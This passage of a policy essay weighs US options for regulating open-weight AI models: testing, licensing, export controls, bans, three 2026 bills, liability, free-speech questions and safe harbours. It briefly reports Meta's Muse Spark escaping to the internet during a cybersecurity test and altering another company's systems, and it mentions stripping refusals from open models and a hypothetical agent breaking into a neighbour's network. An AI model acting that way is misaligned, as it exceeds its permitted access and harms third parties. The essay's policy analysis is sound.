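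A testing rule works only if officials hear about a model before its release, obtain the weights, and employ people who know how to attack them. A 2025 Senate bill follows the usual design. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would require the Department of Energy to launch a testing programme within 90 days for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could deploy such a system without taking part, and publishing it as open source would count as deployment. Violations would cost $1 million a day.

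Under a licensing system, the government also has to decide what counts as safe enough, and do so quickly, because developers can't publish until the government approves their models. CAISI spent about three weeks examining GLM-5.2. At that rate, one team would need more than 11,000 years to examine the 200,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face hosted in July 2025, so licensing is feasible only for a small number of models.

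Export controls apply to things sent across a border, so officials must be able to track chips, rented computers and unpublished weights. A ban requires powers over the hosts that store a model, the cloud companies that run it and the businesses that use it.

| Option | Does it reach a small American team? | Does it reach a foreign laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Only if the threshold is low or depends on dangerous skills | Only if it wants American customers or its own government cooperates |
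| Licensing | As for testing, but waiting for an answer adds to the cost | As for testing |
| Export controls | Yes, until it publishes | Through the chips it buys or rents |
| Ban | Yes, if it uses its real name | No, but it reaches the laboratory's American customers |

A foreign laboratory that wants nothing from the United States can ignore most of these measures. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so the American debate in 2026 was largely about how to handle models whose developers the government could not command.

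### Kimi K3 and the dispute of 2026

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence for access to them. The department also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all of these plans.

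In mid-July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing New York Times reporting, says senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

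The industry objected quickly. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X, and Nvidia organised a letter that Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed. The letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models are not inherently safe because attackers can breach them too. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, while Anthropic did not sign.

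On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement saying that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

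The administration backed away from restrictions and focused on making American models more competitive. By August, its voluntary safety review apparently did not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to the campaign Nvidia led. His explanation is plausible but hard to check because little about the programme is public.

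### Lobbying and commercial interests

Anthropic's denial does not quite contradict the reports about its lobbying. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights as a category. A company could seek those restrictions without seeking such a ban, and one article in Just Security interprets Anthropic's position as aimed at Chinese models rather than open ones. An unnamed source close to the administration made a stronger allegation, telling Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed banning open-source models every three to five months. The source did not name the laboratories.

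Both companies sell access to closed models and were planning to offer shares to the public, so cheap rivals threaten their income. OpenAI also publishes some weights, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused the closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Masnick (2026) was equally scathing in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, pointing out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

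Their opponents also had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google rent out computers for the same purpose. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

Since both sides had money at stake, their motives are a poor guide to who was right. Amodei's proposal to test both open and closed models would put some burden on Anthropic too. But Anthropic's later conduct gives critics some support. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the leading bill in Congress and said it might make dangerous releases harder to stop.

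### Whether reviews should cover open weights

MacCarthy's best argument for including open models in safety reviews is that it would be strange to test a closed model thoroughly and then excuse its successor because anyone can download it. The example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version.

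Critics say such tests are pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards later, but reviewers can also test a copy without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy replies instead that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. That is true, but it is a weaker reply because the developer of a closed model can still close accounts.

MacCarthy wants to ban any model that fails, and to enforce the ban through hosts such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He compares it to laws against guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them. The comparison with guns is rather weak, because a gun has to be made and carried, while a file can be copied across the internet in minutes. Child pornography is a closer match. Laws against it have driven it off ordinary websites but have not eliminated it. A ban on a dangerous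 model could likewise keep it away from casual users, though not from a gang with its own computers.

The ban would also affect honest users. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". This harm is easier to justify when a ban covers one model that has failed a test than when it covers every model from one country.

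One argument against Chinese models concerns trade rather than misuse. The claim is that China subsidises its models and gives them away to damage American companies, which trade lawyers call dumping. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which criticises restrictions, considers this argument more plausible than the others. The usual remedy for dumping is a duty that raises the price of the import, but a free download has no price to raise and doesn't go through customs. Even a trade measure that worked would protect American developers from competition without protecting hospitals from misuse.

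### The three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, none of them enacted. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, as Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

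MONITOR is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, would leave testing to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss open weights under any of the three, but FRONTIER's July version was fairly specific about them.

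That version, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Duties rose with the developer's size, measured over three years:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit |
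| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its risks continuously |

The bill treated publishing weights as deploying a model. It listed releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that had offered a model online and then released its weights would have to assess the risk again. Developers would have to protect unpublished weights from theft, but would have no duty to recover or monitor published ones. The bill counted a developer's own later training towards the threshold, but not training by strangers.

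One clause of the bill affects marginal risk. It excused a developer if its model only gave out information that people could get elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models did not count as a source. So a developer probably could not defend a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's open model. This would address much of the complaint by Özcan and colleagues about a moving target.

Most open developers with modest computing power would never have to make that defence, because the bill's threshold is the same as California's. Even a developer above it might avoid the heavier duties. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year, or about $650 million over three years at that rate, so it would count as large only if its staff and other development costs came to another $350 million. The regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the compute needed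 for any given skill keeps falling. Fears that this version would end open release were therefore largely unfounded.

Its emergency powers were stronger. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model's development or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Disobeying could cost $10 million a day. Such an order could work well before a model was published, but afterwards it could bind the developer and not the people who already had copies.

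Trahan's revision changed how the bill treats state law. The July version was aimed at laws like California's SB 53 and would have stopped states from imposing new rules on frontier safety plans, audits and incident reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representative Jay Obernolte's bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Obernolte, a Republican, led that version with Trahan but has not formally joined the new one.

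### Who would pay under the bills

Fines under the July FRONTIER text would go to the government, so the hospital would get nothing from them. Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable provision in the other two bills.

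Critics of the SAFE draft, including Jacob Robinson, claim that it would end open-weight release because it would apply to later fine-tuned versions. The worry has some basis. A model could meet the government's standards at release and fail them after someone else spent a weekend fine-tuning it, and the developer would have no way to know what that copy was doing.

But the claim depends on whose model a fine-tuned copy is considered to be. If a court treated the six-person company's hacking model as the laboratory's own and held the laboratory liable however careful it had been, the laboratory would be insuring everyone who ever modified its weights, and few companies would accept that. California's vetoed SB 1047 also covered cheaply altered copies, but it required only reasonable care. If SAFE followed the July FRONTIER text and counted only training by the developer itself, the laboratory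 would be responsible only for the version it published.

The word "unintended" plainly covers an agent that breaks into a neighbour's network while doing a harmless job for its user. It fits the hospital attack less well, because the model attacked on the criminal's instructions. Most deliberate misuse falls outside the rule if "unintended" refers to what the user intended, but nearly all of it falls inside if the word refers to what the developer intended.

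Even on the harshest reading of the bill, "end" overstates its effect. The bill is about frontier AI, so it should leave small models alone, and Chinese laboratories would keep publishing. On that reading, it could still stop American companies from publishing anything near the frontier, which is a serious objection. The sponsors could remove this objection by stating that a developer is responsible for its own version, including copies with the refusals removed, but not for dangerous skills that other people add. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer first released an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Beyer said in November that they wanted further comments, so they have time to make this change.

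SAFE's timetable may be a bigger weakness. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would not apply for 18 months. If open models stay four to six months behind closed ones, a skill found only in closed models when the bill passes would appear in downloadable models about a year before those provisions applied.

### Where export controls can work

Export controls can have drastic effects when a developer has not released a model's weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. The letter would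 have had almost no effect if the weights had already been public.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is an American developer's unpublished weights. Controlling those would not help with models trained in China, so the government also has to control access to chips and to the stronger models that Chinese developers learn from through distillation. Amodei favours both controls. He argues that China makes too few chips for its models to overtake American ones, and that distillation lets its laboratories partly evade the limits on chips.

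The effect of chip controls depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose controls leave a laboratory with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. The delay before it can train a given model is then about 2.1 years if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, one year if it falls 10-fold, and seven months if it falls 60-fold. This calculation ignores smuggling and assumes that the laboratory improves its methods as fast as everyone else. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls may delay development but thinks they are unlikely to succeed when developers worldwide share and adapt open models. The calculation supports that view if success means permanently preventing a skill from spreading. But a delay of seven months to two years would be useful if software companies and hospitals used it to repair their systems.

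Chip controls do little to restrict small teams that fine-tune models. The six-person company rented its chips for a few thousand dollars, and no practical limit on chips would prevent a job that small.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

If the government forbids an American developer to publish model weights, the developer might argue that weights are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

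The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s American export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained its publication in advance, because they gave officials too much discretion and courts too little chance to review officials' decisions. The full court cancelled that ruling by agreeing to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

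Neither court ruled that the government can't regulate code. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had published a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but held that the order targeted what the program did. Under that approach, a restriction must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

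Weights are harder to describe as speech than source code, because people write and read source code, whereas training sets the weights and nobody can read billions of numbers for their meaning. But researchers publish weights to share their findings, and other researchers study them. A court could reasonably go either way on whether weights are speech. It seems more likely to let the government regulate what a model can do, following the approach in the DVD case, than to place weights outside the First Amendment altogether.

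Vagle's advice is therefore sensible for legislators who can't wait for an answer. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court set out the protections that a licensing system needs. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film is unprotected. The emergency orders in the July version of FRONTIER had some of these protections: they expired, the Secretary had to justify them at a prompt hearing, and the developer could go to court. A licensing law such as MONITOR would need similar limits, including a deadline, because officials could otherwise stop a release by not answering.

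A Chinese laboratory operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download its model might. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist publications before it would deliver them. A ban on downloading every Chinese model could face a similar challenge from American researchers. Restrictions on what companies buy from a foreign business would be easier to defend.

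Some opponents would object to licensing even if the courts upheld it. An article in the Washington Examiner argues that Americans should not need federal permission to publish weights, and that countries wanting their own AI would build on Chinese models if American ones disappeared. It does accept requirements to report serious security incidents.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour encourages developers to meet stated conditions by offering them legal protection. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. The leading American laboratories had asked Congress for this protection so that they could work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation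 of their models. Under the proposal, each laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The purpose is to give people an alternative to Chinese models. The brief says that developers start with Qwen or DeepSeek partly because American companies publish weights irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next release. It also says that tests have found Chinese models easier to manipulate than American ones. Regular American releases would also let many hosts compete to run the same model, which would keep the price near the cost of computing.

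The risks and benefits depend largely on how old the published models would be. The best open models already trail the closed frontier by about four to six months. If a laboratory published its models after a year, they would add little risk, but they would also be less capable than the Chinese models they were meant to replace. If it published them after two months, they would be useful to both the public and criminals, who would get new capabilities two to four months sooner than they do now. The independent evaluation would then have to be strict, and a laboratory that had promised a release date would have a strong reason to press for a pass. Cooperation between the largest laboratories could also spread from security to prices or the treatment of rivals, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

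A small developer would have little reason to join this scheme, so it would have nothing to show under it. The six-person company does not need permission to cooperate with OpenAI. It might benefit from better models to build on, but it worries about being sued after someone misuses its model, and protection from antitrust law does not shield it from that lawsuit.

A safe harbour for small developers would have to cover misuse claims. It could protect a developer from paying damages for ordinary carelessness if, before publishing, it had:

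- identified the base model and any teacher models
- tested a copy with the refusals removed, and kept the results
- published the known faults
- kept the model private, or limited access to vetted users, if it had trained it in a listed dangerous skill

If a developer expects a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $300,000 to defend, safe-harbour protection is worth $3,000 to it, while the fine-tuning tests described earlier cost $200 to $400. A developer with too little money to be much influenced by the threat of damages might still run the tests to avoid legal fees. The six-person company would not qualify for the safe harbour, because it tested no altered copy and gave everyone a model trained to find weak points in networks.

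Victims could object that they would lose claims they have now. They would usually lose little against small developers, few of which could pay much anyway, but they would lose a lot if the protection also covered rich developers, so it should cover only small ones. The conditions for protection would also go out of date. A test that was adequate for gpt-oss in August 2025 would not have measured whether a model could attack Firefox in the autumn of 2026. Someone would have to revise the conditions at least once a year, and a developer that found a danger they didn't cover should lose its protection if it published anyway.

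### A test for blocking a release

Buytaert once thought that software needed something like the American agency that approves drugs. In *Responsibility follows control* he now prefers the way governments regulate cars, with safety standards for makers, licences for drivers, and duties on bars that serve drunk customers. He would block the release of a model only if there was clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

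1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, or would it only move access to another country or another site?

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparably systemic harm, not ordinary fraud or abuse. A single attack on a hospital would not qualify, though a model that let one person shut down hundreds of hospitals might. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

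Suppose an American company wants to publish a model exactly as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download. However dangerous Kimi is, a second model like it would make catastrophe hardly any easier to cause. Blocking the new model would not reduce the danger, because criminals would download Kimi instead. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* makes the same point about biological and other weapons, and adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever rules the United States sets for its own developers. For both reasons, the government should let the company publish.

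That answer holds only if the models are equal. Two models can have the same overall score while one of them knows much more about viruses. The American model might also run on a gaming card while the Chinese one needs a rack of expensive chips, which would let far more people use the same capability. Officials can find such differences only by testing the model before release, with its refusals removed. Buytaert's criterion for blocking a release therefore depends on a rule that requires testing, and he does expect developers to test their models.

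If each new model adds only a little risk beyond those already available, the answer to Buytaert's first question can be no every time, even as the total risk grows. Any measure of marginal risk has this weakness unless the government compares each model with those available at a fixed date. The answer might then be yes even for a model that only equals Kimi. But the answer to his second question would still be no while Kimi stayed online, so the company could publish its model.

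The second answer could change if other governments cooperated. Amodei says tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to limited measures against biological weapons because they would protect China too. MacCarthy points out that the United States and China already work together against child pornography networks. An agreement could not recall models that people have already downloaded. But if it kept the next dangerous model off both Chinese and American sites, stopping an American company from publishing an equally capable one would then keep that capability from most of the people who might misuse it.
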